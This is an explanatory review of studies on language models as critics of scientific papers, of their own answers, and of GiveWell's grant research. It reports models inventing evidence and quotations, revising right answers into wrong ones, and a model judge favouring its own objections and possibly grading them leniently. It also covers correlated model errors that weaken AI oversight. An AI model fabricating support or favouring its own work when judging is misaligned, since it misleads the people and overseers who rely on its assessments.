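| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct objections were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human on all three tests combined is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models scored too close to the best human to tell which was better.

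Kim and colleagues regard the cap of five objections as a handicap for the models. The cap certainly limits the models' coverage, but it probably raises the average significance of their objections. Human reviewers were not asked for only their top five, and a reviewer who also lists a few typos has a lower average than one who stops after the five most serious problems. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from the instructions.

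All three models date from late 2025. Developers have since released stronger ones, but these don't always cover more of the human objections. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from 78 of the papers, Claude Opus 4.7 covered 39.0% of the human objections that had passed all three tests, barely more than Opus 4.5 (38.4%). GPT-5.4 covered 26.6%, less than GPT-5.2 (32.3%), partly because it wrote fewer objections.

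### Why three models count for about two

If the three models' lists were independent and each covered 26.9% of a human's objections (the figure behind the rounded 27%), an objection would escape all three with a probability of 0.731³, or 39%. Together they would cover 61%:

1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 0.61

Together, the three models covered 46% of the human objections, about what two independent reviewers covering 26.9% each would cover (1 − 0.731² = 0.47). The result is similar for the human objections that passed all three tests. The three models covered 59% of those, the same as two independent models covering 36.3% each would, while three independent models would cover 74%.

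These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for one model is 21.3% to 32.6%. At the low end, three independent models would reach only 51%, which is within the interval for the actual three (39.4% to 53.9%). But both estimates come from the same papers and the same matcher, so errors would tend to push them in the same direction, and the shortfall is probably real.

One explanation is that some objections are harder to find than others, which makes the formula for independent critics overestimate coverage. If obvious and obscure objections are equally common, and each model has a 53% chance of raising any given obvious one and a 1% chance of raising any given obscure one, then one model covers 27% of all objections on average and three cover 46%.

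The models may also miss the same objections because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Suppose every objection is equally hard to find, but on 43% of them the three models act as copies, either all raising the objection or all missing it. If they act independently on the rest, together they again cover 46%.

We can't tell these explanations apart using the coverage figures, but the difference matters to an author choosing a fourth critic. Adding a human would help only a little more than adding another model if the missed objections are obscure to everyone, but there is good reason to ask a human if the models share a blind spot that humans don't have.

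There is some evidence that different models share blind spots. Kim and colleagues paired objections to the same paper and found that 21% of pairs from two different models made the same point, compared with 5% of pairs from a model and a human and 3% of pairs from two humans. If the models agreed only because some objections are obvious to everyone, the humans should have agreed with one another more often.

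List length accounts for some of this difference. The models had to choose their most serious objections, which pushes them towards the same few, while the humans also listed minor points that nobody else would raise. An average AI objection had roughly 0.9 counterparts in another model's list (21% of 4.2), and an average human objection had about 0.3 in another human's (3.4% of 8.8). By that measure, the models agreed about three times as often as the humans, rather than six.

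Kim and colleagues also simulated different panels for the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews. They counted objections that passed all three tests and that no other reviewer on the panel had raised.

| Panel | Objections per paper | Sound and raised by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 3.5 |
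| Three AIs | 12.7 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with a model didn't lower this count, but replacing all three humans more than halved it. The count is a little unfair to the models, since their lists were short and a fatal flaw that all three spotted adds nothing to it. Still, 45% of the human panel's objections were not raised by anyone else on the panel, compared with 24% for the AI panel, so shorter lists don't fully explain the difference.

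### Sixteen kinds of mistake

The scientists also wrote comments on individual objections and whole reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the models' faults into 16 categories. Five of these account for almost three-quarters of the comments:

| Fault | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Harsh, unrealistic or out-of-scope demands | 46 |
| Claiming that something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
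| Repeating the other models' objections | 28 |
| Vague or wordy criticism that recommends nothing | 24 |

Two more categories have over ten comments each, trivial complaints (16) and confusion about technical terms (13). The models also cited evidence published after the manuscript, exaggerated small inconsistencies, and criticised authors for limitations they had already admitted. The remaining categories are misread figures, inaccurate or invented quotations, overlooked supplementary material, disregard for the authors' own earlier work, a misread table, and an inability to analyse figures. Kim and colleagues call all 16 categories recurring, but the last two have only one comment each.

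The most common fault often involved a criticism that would have been reasonable elsewhere. One of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. A physicist replied that this was true but irrelevant, because the research centre CERN keeps such material internally and the field doesn't expect authors to release it. An author who wants to know what reviewers will say needs a critic that accounts for the field's norms, even those an outsider might reasonably think should change.

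Objections that a paper is missing something are easier to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known error in climate models. The manuscript described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to document length. When the paper, its supplements and its code exceed what a language model can process at once, the model works from a summary that leaves out details.

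Both faults waste the author's time. They can also lower coverage indirectly, because an author who has read three objections that the paper already answers may skim the fourth. Authors know their own paper well enough to spot most false claims that something is missing. Judging whether a demand is unrealistic takes more experience, and a student might spend a month on an experiment that no reviewer would have requested.

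The scientists also praised the models, most often for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28). In a paper on quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the published equations with the code and found that a reader couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who judged that objection admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. The model's advantage here comes more from doing slow checks than from insight, but the objection is just as useful to the author.

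### Longer lists

A limit of five objections may be too low to show what a model can find. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five to fifteen, its coverage of the human objections that had passed all three tests rose from 27% to 42%. The average number of objections it wrote rose from 3.6 to 7.4, even though 3.6 was already below the old limit. The limit therefore seems to affect how selective the model is, not just when it stops.

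The extra objections didn't seem worse, since about 95% passed all three tests at either limit. But the judge was a language model, and it was lenient. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's objections on the benchmark, whereas the scientists had passed 60% of those in the main study.

Parsa and Rezaei generated far more objections, 512 for each of ten machine-learning papers. The papers' human reviewers had raised 178 distinct objections in total. Parsa and Rezaei first asked the model DeepSeek V4 Flash for objections repeatedly, with instructions to focus on different aspects of the paper. The combined list covered 80 of the reviewers' 178 objections, or 44.9%. Only 656 of the model's 5,120 objections were distinct.

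They then had a program compare each new objection with those already on the list and reject near-duplicates. The program also gave the model objections to avoid and kept prompting it until the list had 512 distinct ones. Coverage rose to 140 of 178, or 78.7%. Coverage weighted by seriousness rose from 49.5% to 84.9%.

With the second method, the model wrote over 16,000 objections to get 5,120 distinct ones and processed about five times as much text as before. Returns diminished, and the last 128 objections per paper added only nine matches across all ten papers.

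The model could therefore have raised most of the objections that repeated sampling missed. Of the four places where an objection can get lost, these were lost in generation, because the model had the relevant knowledge but hadn't produced the objection. The reason the remaining 38 were missing is less clear. The model may have lacked some fact, or another thousand attempts might have produced them.

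The 78.7% figure may be too high, because longer lists produce more false matches. If one in a thousand non-matching pairs were independently judged a match by mistake, an objection missing from a list of 512 would still have a 40% chance of being counted as covered. A list of distinct objections also gives more varied chances for a false match than one full of repeats, so some of the improvement over simple sampling could come from false matches.

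Combining objections from different models also increased coverage. On 93 papers, 32 objections from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 38.7% of the reviewers' objections and 32 from DeepSeek covered 42.3%. Together, the two lists covered 53.5%, less than the 65% expected if the models were independent.

### What is lost in shortening them

Few people want to read hundreds of objections to their paper, so Parsa and Rezaei tested whether models could cut a list of 256 to 32 without losing the ones that reviewers had raised. They sorted similar objections into groups, and a model chose one from each group using only the paper as a guide. In one version, the model Qwen scored the objections one at a time, and in another, Kimi compared them with each other in a tournament.

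| List | Weighted coverage | Coverage of major objections |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 objections | 79% | 94% |
| Best possible 32 | 79% | 94% |
| Best possible choice from each group | 76% | 87% |
| 32 chosen by Kimi | 44% | 73% |
| 32 chosen by Qwen | 40% | 64% |

A list of 32 objections could have covered everything the longer list did, but the models' selections covered only about half of it. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong objection within a group, and little came from the grouping itself. In about half of the groups that contained a match, only one objection matched the reviewer's point, and the rest were similar but didn't count. Qwen's scores were almost unrelated to whether an objection had matched (correlation 0.16).

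Poor judgement is probably only part of the reason for this. Parsa and Rezaei found the "best possible" lists by looking at the reviews, which no selector could do before submission. Reviewers raise only some of the valid objections to a paper, so even an excellent judge who picked the 32 most important would lose some matches. This explanation is weaker for major objections, because an excellent judge should keep those, and between a fifth and a third of the ones on the long list were dropped.

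Generating 256 objections and then cutting the list may not have improved coverage. Without weighting, the shortened lists covered 35% and 39% of the reviewers' objections, while GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek had covered 39% and 42% when they wrote only 32 objections from the start. This comparison is loose because the papers were different.

Filtering by quality has a similar drawback. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to remove objections that it rated incorrect, unimportant or poorly supported from the simulated panels' lists. For three human reviewers, this shortened the list from 25.8 objections per paper to 11.8. But it also cut the number of sound objections raised by only one reviewer from 3.9 to 1.9, although the filter was meant to keep these.

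Keeping the long list isn't an easy alternative. Only about 13 of the 256 objections per paper, or 5%, matched anything a reviewer had written. Some of the others were good objections that reviewers had missed, but the author would have to read the whole list to find them. An author who knows the subject might choose better than Qwen did, or might be quick to cross out the objections that would be hardest to fix. Parsa and Rezaei had begun asking people to make the same selection, but hadn't collected enough results to compare people with the models.

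### Why some studies report much higher coverage

Other studies give figures that seem hard to reconcile with 27%. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences. For the 2025 papers, they broke the reviews into separate weaknesses and had another model check whether each weakness raised by a human also appeared in the AI review. On average, a model covered 79% of the weaknesses humans raised, with DeepSeek-V3 covering 70% and GPT-5 93%.

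In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five automated reviewing systems on 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews.

| Study and critic | Objections in the list | Measured against | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 4.2 | One human's review | 27% |
| Kim and colleagues, three models | 12.7 | One human's review | 46% |
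| Parsa and Rezaei, repeated sampling | 512 | All reviewers' objections, merged | 45% |
| Parsa and Rezaei, distinct objections only | 512 | All reviewers' objections, merged | 79% |
| Żurawicki and colleagues, average model | 7.0 | Human reviewers' weaknesses | 79% |
| Phan and colleagues, Reviewer2 | Varies | Critical flaws found by humans or systems | 64% |

List length explains some of the differences in coverage, but about three extra objections can't plausibly explain the largest one. In Żurawicki and colleagues' study, GPT-5 wrote about 10 weaknesses per paper and covered 93% of the human objections. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote about 7 objections and covered 42%, even though that figure counts only the better human objections, which are easier to cover.

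The matching rule probably matters more. In Kim and colleagues' study, one model scored 64% when a match only had to concern the same part of the paper, and 27% when it had to make the same criticism. The 79% average is closer to the first figure. Żurawicki and colleagues used a fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, to decide what counted as covered, and a lenient matcher could easily credit "the experiments are too limited" with covering several specific complaints about experiments. By the same method, models covered 89% of the *strengths* that humans mentioned, which suggests leniency, since praise is often general enough to match almost anything.

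The manuscripts may also have raised coverage. Żurawicki and colleagues couldn't always obtain the version that reviewers had read, so they sometimes used revised papers. They argue that coverage above 90% suggests these were good substitutes, but coverage could equally be high because the papers had been revised. Authors often respond to a review by adding a paragraph about the weakness, and a model that reads the revised paper can then take the objection from that paragraph.

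Some of the human reviewers had probably used models too. Phan and colleagues cite estimates that 17% to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences involved AI assistance. If a reviewer used a model to suggest objections, a high score partly measures how well one model predicts another's output. Many of the papers in Kim and colleagues' study are older, which would make this less of a problem, and they come from the natural sciences, where models may also be worse at predicting what reviewers tend to ask.

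Phan and colleagues pooled every flaw that any human or system had reported, had a model check each against the manuscript, and calculated what share of the confirmed flaws each reviewer had found. This differs from coverage, which is the share of the human's objections that the system also raised. Suppose a human raises 5 valid objections to a paper and a system raises 15, with 2 in common. The pool contains 18 flaws, so the human has found 28% and the system 83%. But the system has covered only 2 of the human's 5 objections, or 40%.

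This method gives a system credit for flaws that no human noticed, which is fair if the question is who finds more. But it gives little evidence of whether the system would prepare an author for the reviewers. It also favours anyone who lists many objections, because their own objections make up much of the pool. The results depend on the checking model too, which agreed with experts only 77% of the time on whether a flaw was valid.

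Merging several human reviews, as Parsa and Rezaei did, adds objections to cover but doesn't necessarily make each one harder to find. Phan and colleagues found that 84% of the flaws humans raised were each raised by only one reviewer, so an author who anticipates most of one referee's report should still expect new objections from the next. Kim and colleagues' figures are the best guide for most authors, because the researchers used a strict rule, checked their matcher against human labels, and gave the models the manuscript reviewers had seen.

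### What models raise too often and too rarely

An author could make better use of a model if the objections it missed followed a pattern. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked for such a pattern in reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each paper with the same instructions. A program sorted all the weaknesses that humans and models mentioned into 14 themes, such as poor writing, weak theory and unreliable benchmarks.

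Human and model reviews shared several of the main themes, but the models' reviews more often included the objection that a paper compared its method with too few existing ones. Concerns about how much computing the method needs were more common in the human reviews. Missing comparisons are probably a common objection in model reviews because almost any paper could include one more, and asking for it takes little knowledge of the subject. Human reviewers may be quicker to raise computing needs if they have used similar programs that took a week to run.

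These are shares of all the weaknesses that each reviewer mentioned, so a model that criticizes the comparisons in every paper will have a smaller share of objections about cost, even if it raises cost as often as humans do. The shares also don't show whether humans and models raised a theme about the same papers. Two critics can each devote a tenth of their objections to cost without ever raising it about the same paper.

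Automated reviewers may also miss objections about novelty. In Phan and colleagues' comparison, 11% of the points in human reviews concerned whether the work was new and how it related to earlier research. For four of the five automated systems, the share was between 6% and 9%. One system, SEA, described the work as novel in 83% of its statements on the subject, compared with 62% for humans, so it would give an author little warning that a reviewer had seen the idea before. But DeepReview, the only one of the five that searched the literature, called the work novel in just 41%. Access to earlier papers may explain the lower figure, though the systems differed in other ways too.

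The fifth system, TreeReview, devoted 26% of its points to clarity and presentation, about three times the human share. Attention to mathematics varied just as much between models, so an author can't assume that a bias found in one model applies to another. Żurawicki and colleagues found that 43% of human reviews engaged with a paper's equations or formal results, compared with 76% of GPT-5's reviews and 29% of DeepSeek-V3's.

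Models also seem worse than human reviewers at judging how much a paper's weaknesses matter. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that all three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks above those accepted only as posters. This comparison unfairly favors the human reviewers, because their ratings helped determine the decisions. Still, the result fits the scientists' complaints in Kim and colleagues' study that the models treated ordinary limitations as serious faults.

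Some gaps are easy to fix once an author knows about the model's bias. The author can tell the model to ask about computing costs, or give it recent papers and ask whether the idea is new. This works only for subjects the author already suspects the model of neglecting.

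## Language models criticising their own answers

People often ask a language model to criticise its own answer, rather than someone else's work such as a scientist's paper. This is called self-critique. For example, a planner might ask a model to cost the minibus scheme, then ask the same model what is wrong with the costing, and then tell it to fix the problems.

The experiments below measured whether models reached right answers, found errors in code or agreed with one another. None measured how many of real critics' objections a model raises against its own work.

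### The loop and its critic

In self-critique, a model writes an answer, then criticises and revises it repeatedly until a stopping rule is met. The critique can miss a real flaw or invent one. The revision can leave a real flaw in place, or spoil a sound passage to satisfy an invented objection. If the rule is to stop when the critic finds no more flaws, a critic that misses more flaws will end the process sooner.

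There are four common ways to supply the critique:

- **The same conversation.** The critic sees the question, the answer and any reasoning that led to it, and all of this text influences what it writes next.
- **A fresh copy.** The planner opens a new conversation with the same model and pastes in the costing as if a stranger had written it. The earlier reasoning is gone, but the weights are the same, so any fact the first copy lacked is still missing.
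- **A different model.** The weights differ, though the training text probably overlaps a good deal.
- **An outside check.** A test suite runs a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

An outside check doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but it covers only what someone has stated precisely. For example, a spreadsheet can show that the planner's totals don't add up, but not that a nurse will turn down a shift because she can't predict when her minibus will arrive.

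An early study shows how much the stopping rule can matter. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review and revise its answers to 200 school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers used the answer key to stop revising an answer once it was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. A planner has no such key.

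### Recognising a flaw and stating it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) separates three abilities: writing a good answer, telling a good answer from a bad one, and stating what is wrong with the bad one. A model with the second ability may lack the third. For example, it may give a low probability that a summary is accurate, yet write a critique of the summary's style that doesn't mention the false sentence.

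Saunders and colleagues trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries, including the models' own. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But the measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into a critique. The planner would not see objections that were left out in this way.

OpenAI later trained a critic specifically for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the critic could learn from these examples. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also invented more bugs than people did. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented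 fewer.

That critic needed special training, but by 2026 general-purpose models reviewing papers were comparing scientists' equations with their code. Pointing out a flaw in someone else's work has therefore become a fairly ordinary skill for these models.

### The same error under two names

A model may fail to correct its own error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't apply that knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same false statement, that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

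Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that another model had inserted, and 448 harder problems with real errors from language models' solutions. The measure compares how often a model still reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

One small model correctly answered 90.6% of the trivial questions when the error was the user's and 46.2% when the error was its own. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 1 − 46.2/90.6, or 49%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

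Tsui traces the problem to training examples. In ordinary collections of instructions and answers, the typical answer contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers to ones that change course halfway. In collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contains dozens of these phrases. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%.

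Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on average, and a few corrected themselves slightly more often than they corrected the user. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning turned off and 84.3% of the time with it on. The main change since Huang and colleagues' study is that today's leading models reason before they answer. The models in that study had little training in changing course.

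The blind spot is a poor guide to how well self-critique works in practice, though. Every problem in the tests contained an error, so a model that treated every answer as wrong would do well, and the figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Most of the errors also weren't the tested model's own, and a model that would never write "1 + 1 = 3" can easily spot it.

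Tsui also tested models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that many, and might catch more if explicitly asked for criticism. Still, pasting an answer into a new conversation seems to help much less with a model's real mistakes than with planted ones.

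### What slips through

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A critic then judges each answer right or wrong, and misjudges 20 of them. If the critic shares half of the model's errors, it accepts 10 of the 20 wrong answers. An equally accurate critic whose errors are independent of the model's accepts four, because it misjudges 20% of wrong answers, the same rate as for right ones.

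| Out of 100 answers | Critic that shares half the errors | Independent critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong answers caught | 10 | 16 |
| Right answers criticised by mistake | 10 | 16 |
| Share of objections that are correct | 50% | 50% |

The critic with shared errors misses two and a half times as many errors as the other critic. But half of each critic's objections are correct, so a user who checks only the objections would find the two equally reliable. The shared-error critic may even seem more pleasant to work with, since it makes 20 objections instead of 32.

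An independent critic's advantage can disappear when the model revises its answers. Suppose the model fixes every error the critic catches but also accepts half of the mistaken objections, turning right answers into wrong ones. It ends with 15 wrong answers after the first critic and 12 after the independent one. If it accepts every mistaken objection, it ends with 20 wrong answers in both cases, the same number it started with.

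Running the critic again doesn't help if it makes the same errors each time. At the rates in Tsui's test of uncorrected errors, a fresh copy would miss 18 or 19 of the 20 wrong answers, compared with 10 in the example.

A different model should share fewer of the first model's errors, but its errors may still be far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

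Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much more often models agree than their accuracy alone would predict, and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, using a rival company's best model as the critic will add less and less.

A critic that shares errors can still be useful if it solves the problem itself and compares answers, because two different wrong answers still show that there is an error. If the critic in the example gave the same wrong answer on six of the ten shared errors, only those six would go unnoticed. Comparing answers works for sums and multiple-choice questions, but less well for a transport plan, since two sound plans can differ in almost every detail.

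### Preferring one's own

A model that judges answers may also favour those it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could identify their own summaries more often than chance. When extra training changed how well models recognised their own writing, those that recognised it better also favoured it more. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges also give higher scores to other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

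The most lopsided result comes from Parsa and Rezaei, who mixed GPT-5.6 Sol's objections to scientific papers with those of other models and had Sol choose which to keep. With the source labels removed, 319 of the 320 objections Sol chose were its own.

The quality of Sol's objections alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided choice, because when each model wrote its own list, Sol's covered slightly fewer of the human reviewers' objections than DeepSeek's did. Sol may have favoured its own style, or it may have applied the same idea of a serious flaw when choosing objections as when writing them. Sol also judged which objections matched the human reviews. If it matched its own wording more leniently, its selections would have appeared to cover more of the human reviewers' objections than they did.

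A planner could easily run into this problem. Adding a second model's objections to the first's makes the list more complete, but if the planner then asks the first model to pick the ten most important, it may drop the second model's. A third model could choose instead, but it may favour whichever of the two it most resembles.

### A sign error in three manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing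 722 manuscripts* (2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker, but the three withdrawn manuscripts did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign. But the withdrawals are not much evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three trace back to one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random error would probably have occurred in one of those anyway.

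It is unclear whether an outside reader or OpenAI itself found the error. According to an October 2026 report by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ), OpenAI announced the error, and a spokesperson said that the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, corrects mistakes it finds and withdraws papers it can't repair. Both possibilities are consistent with this account, so the case can't be counted as a success for either kind of critic. Whatever checking took place before the release missed an error that somebody found within a day of publication.

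OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to come to light. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not an error rate, because the number of errors found depends on how many people have checked the manuscripts. Four days after the release, the Chinese news site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) reported that nobody, including OpenAI's own researchers, had read them all.

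Lean removes the need to trust a model's judgement of its own proof, but someone still has to confirm that the code proves the theorem in the paper. Xena illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but a different mistake could just as easily produce a true statement much weaker than the intended one.

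Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one manuscript, the claimed main result is a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the code proves a corollary from partway through the paper. According to Xena, there is no reason to think that the remaining theorems would fail a careful comparison with their papers, but nobody had yet made one for many of them.

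A Lean expert can usually make the comparison easily, because the statement is short even when the proof is long. But sometimes the statement is long too. The company Axiom's machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

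## Language models as critics of charity research and engineering safety cases

Decisions about whether a donor should pay for bed nets or whether a drone is safe to fly often rest on a long argument with weak points that nobody has noticed. A proof checker can't settle either question. In both charity research and engineering safety, researchers have compared a language model's objections to such arguments with objections that people had already raised. Almost all of those people were insiders, so the results mostly show how much the model's objections overlap with an organisation's criticism of itself.

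### Six kinds of grant

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial in which language models criticised the research behind six kinds of grant. GiveWell studies global health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the ones it considers most cost-effective. Between May and September 2025, its staff developed a three-step procedure:

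1. An AI research tool wrote a 15- to 20-page overview of the academic literature on a programme.
2. A model read the overview, GiveWell's published report and some internal documents. Its instructions were to write down 20 to 30 possible objections, check whether the report already dealt with each one, and keep the 15 that were most original and would most affect the estimate of cost-effectiveness.
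3. Staff who worked on those grants picked out the objections worth investigating.

Running the prompts took about 15 minutes of staff time per area, and reading the results took about an hour.

| Grant area | AI objections | Worth investigating | Of those, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinating drinking water | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating malnourished children | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
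| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | At least 15, from three versions of the exercise | 3 | 0 |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the objections were useful. In the first five areas, staff chose 14 of roughly 85 objections (16%), and six (7%) were both useful and new. By December, staff had the impression that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%, but GiveWell calls this a rough guess and had not repeated the tests systematically.

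"Useful" here means worth looking into, which is a lower standard than being correct and worth acting on. Staff were also judging criticism of GiveWell's own research, and they could have dismissed a good objection as a misunderstanding. Outsiders can check these judgements because GiveWell published the AI's full output.

One of the new objections concerned how GiveWell measured the benefit of treating malnutrition. Programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their worst, and again on discharge. Weight fluctuates, so some children would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate, though the estimate also left out some benefits of treatment, such as those from antibiotics.

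The model gave invented evidence for some sensible objections. One was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, which the model supported with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't exist. Its output also included unsupported numbers, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, and criticisms of data that GiveWell doesn't use. Asking for more citations at the start made the objections worse, so staff asked for sources afterwards, and only for objections that seemed credible.

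### The malaria drugs and the human red team

In seasonal malaria chemoprevention, young children take a three-day course of antimalarial drugs in each month of the peak malaria season. A distributor gives the first dose and leaves the other two with the child's caregiver. GiveWell has directed more than $500 million to these programmes.

While the AI trial was under way, a GiveWell team was also red-teaming the programme's monitoring, delivery and costs, which took several weeks, so staff could check whether the AI would independently raise similar concerns. They judged three of the AI's objections worth investigating, and GiveWell had already thought of all three. The table also includes a concern that GiveWell (2026) attributes to a team of its researchers, without saying whether that team did the red-teaming.

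| Objection | AI | GiveWell's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Caregivers may not give the second and third doses, even if they report doing so | Raised; suggested blood tests and direct observation | Already known |
| Wrong population figures can make the programme's reach look too high | Raised | Already known |
| Families may use bed nets less once their children have the drugs | Raised | Already known |
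| Surveys by firms that the programme's own charity selects may be biased | Not among the three | Raised |

The AI may not have missed the objection in the last row. Staff set aside other AI objections because the human team had already raised them, and this could have been one of them. The AI and the team therefore agreed on more than the table shows. GiveWell's account doesn't list the team's objections, so readers can't calculate the AI's coverage or tell what it missed.

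None of the AI's objections that staff considered worth investigating was new to GiveWell. The human team may not have raised the one about bed nets, because it fell outside the team's subject, but others at GiveWell had.

Hindsight may have made some objections seem more familiar than they were, but GiveWell's cost model already included a 6% reduction for missed doses. GiveWell has since paid for an independent survey of about 1,500 households in Burkina Faso, with blood tests to check what caregivers report. The AI had recommended such tests, but the study can't be credited to it because GiveWell already knew about the problem.

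A reader of GiveWell's forum post suggested that the model might have been repeating GiveWell's ideas from its training text. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell replied that the objections that staff already knew about weren't in the documents they gave the model or in GiveWell's public writing on those subjects. This makes copying unlikely. GiveWell reasonably takes these 11 objections as a sign that AI can find real problems, but a critic that thought exactly as the staff did would also have raised them.

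The AI also warned that adding malaria vaccines to routine immunisation could overload health workers and displace other vaccines, such as the one for measles. An external reviewer had independently called this a high-priority concern. GiveWell doesn't report how many other objections the reviewer raised, so it's unclear what share of them this one match represents.

### Why the AI added little on bed nets

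Bed nets are one of the programmes GiveWell has studied most, and the AI rarely raised anything about them that staff hadn't already considered. Much of the trial's benefit came from comparing GiveWell's reports with published research, and staff had already read most of the research on nets. Phillips accepted a reader's description of language models as a "SuperGoogle", better at finding and summarising information than at original thought.

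The AI found studies on syphilis that GiveWell didn't know about, but a later staff review found others that the AI had missed. Phillips thought the method worked best for subjects with plenty of published research that GiveWell hadn't yet read. It did less well on malaria vaccines, which are too new to have much. The counts in the first table only weakly support this, since syphilis produced two new objections, while nets and vaccines produced one each.

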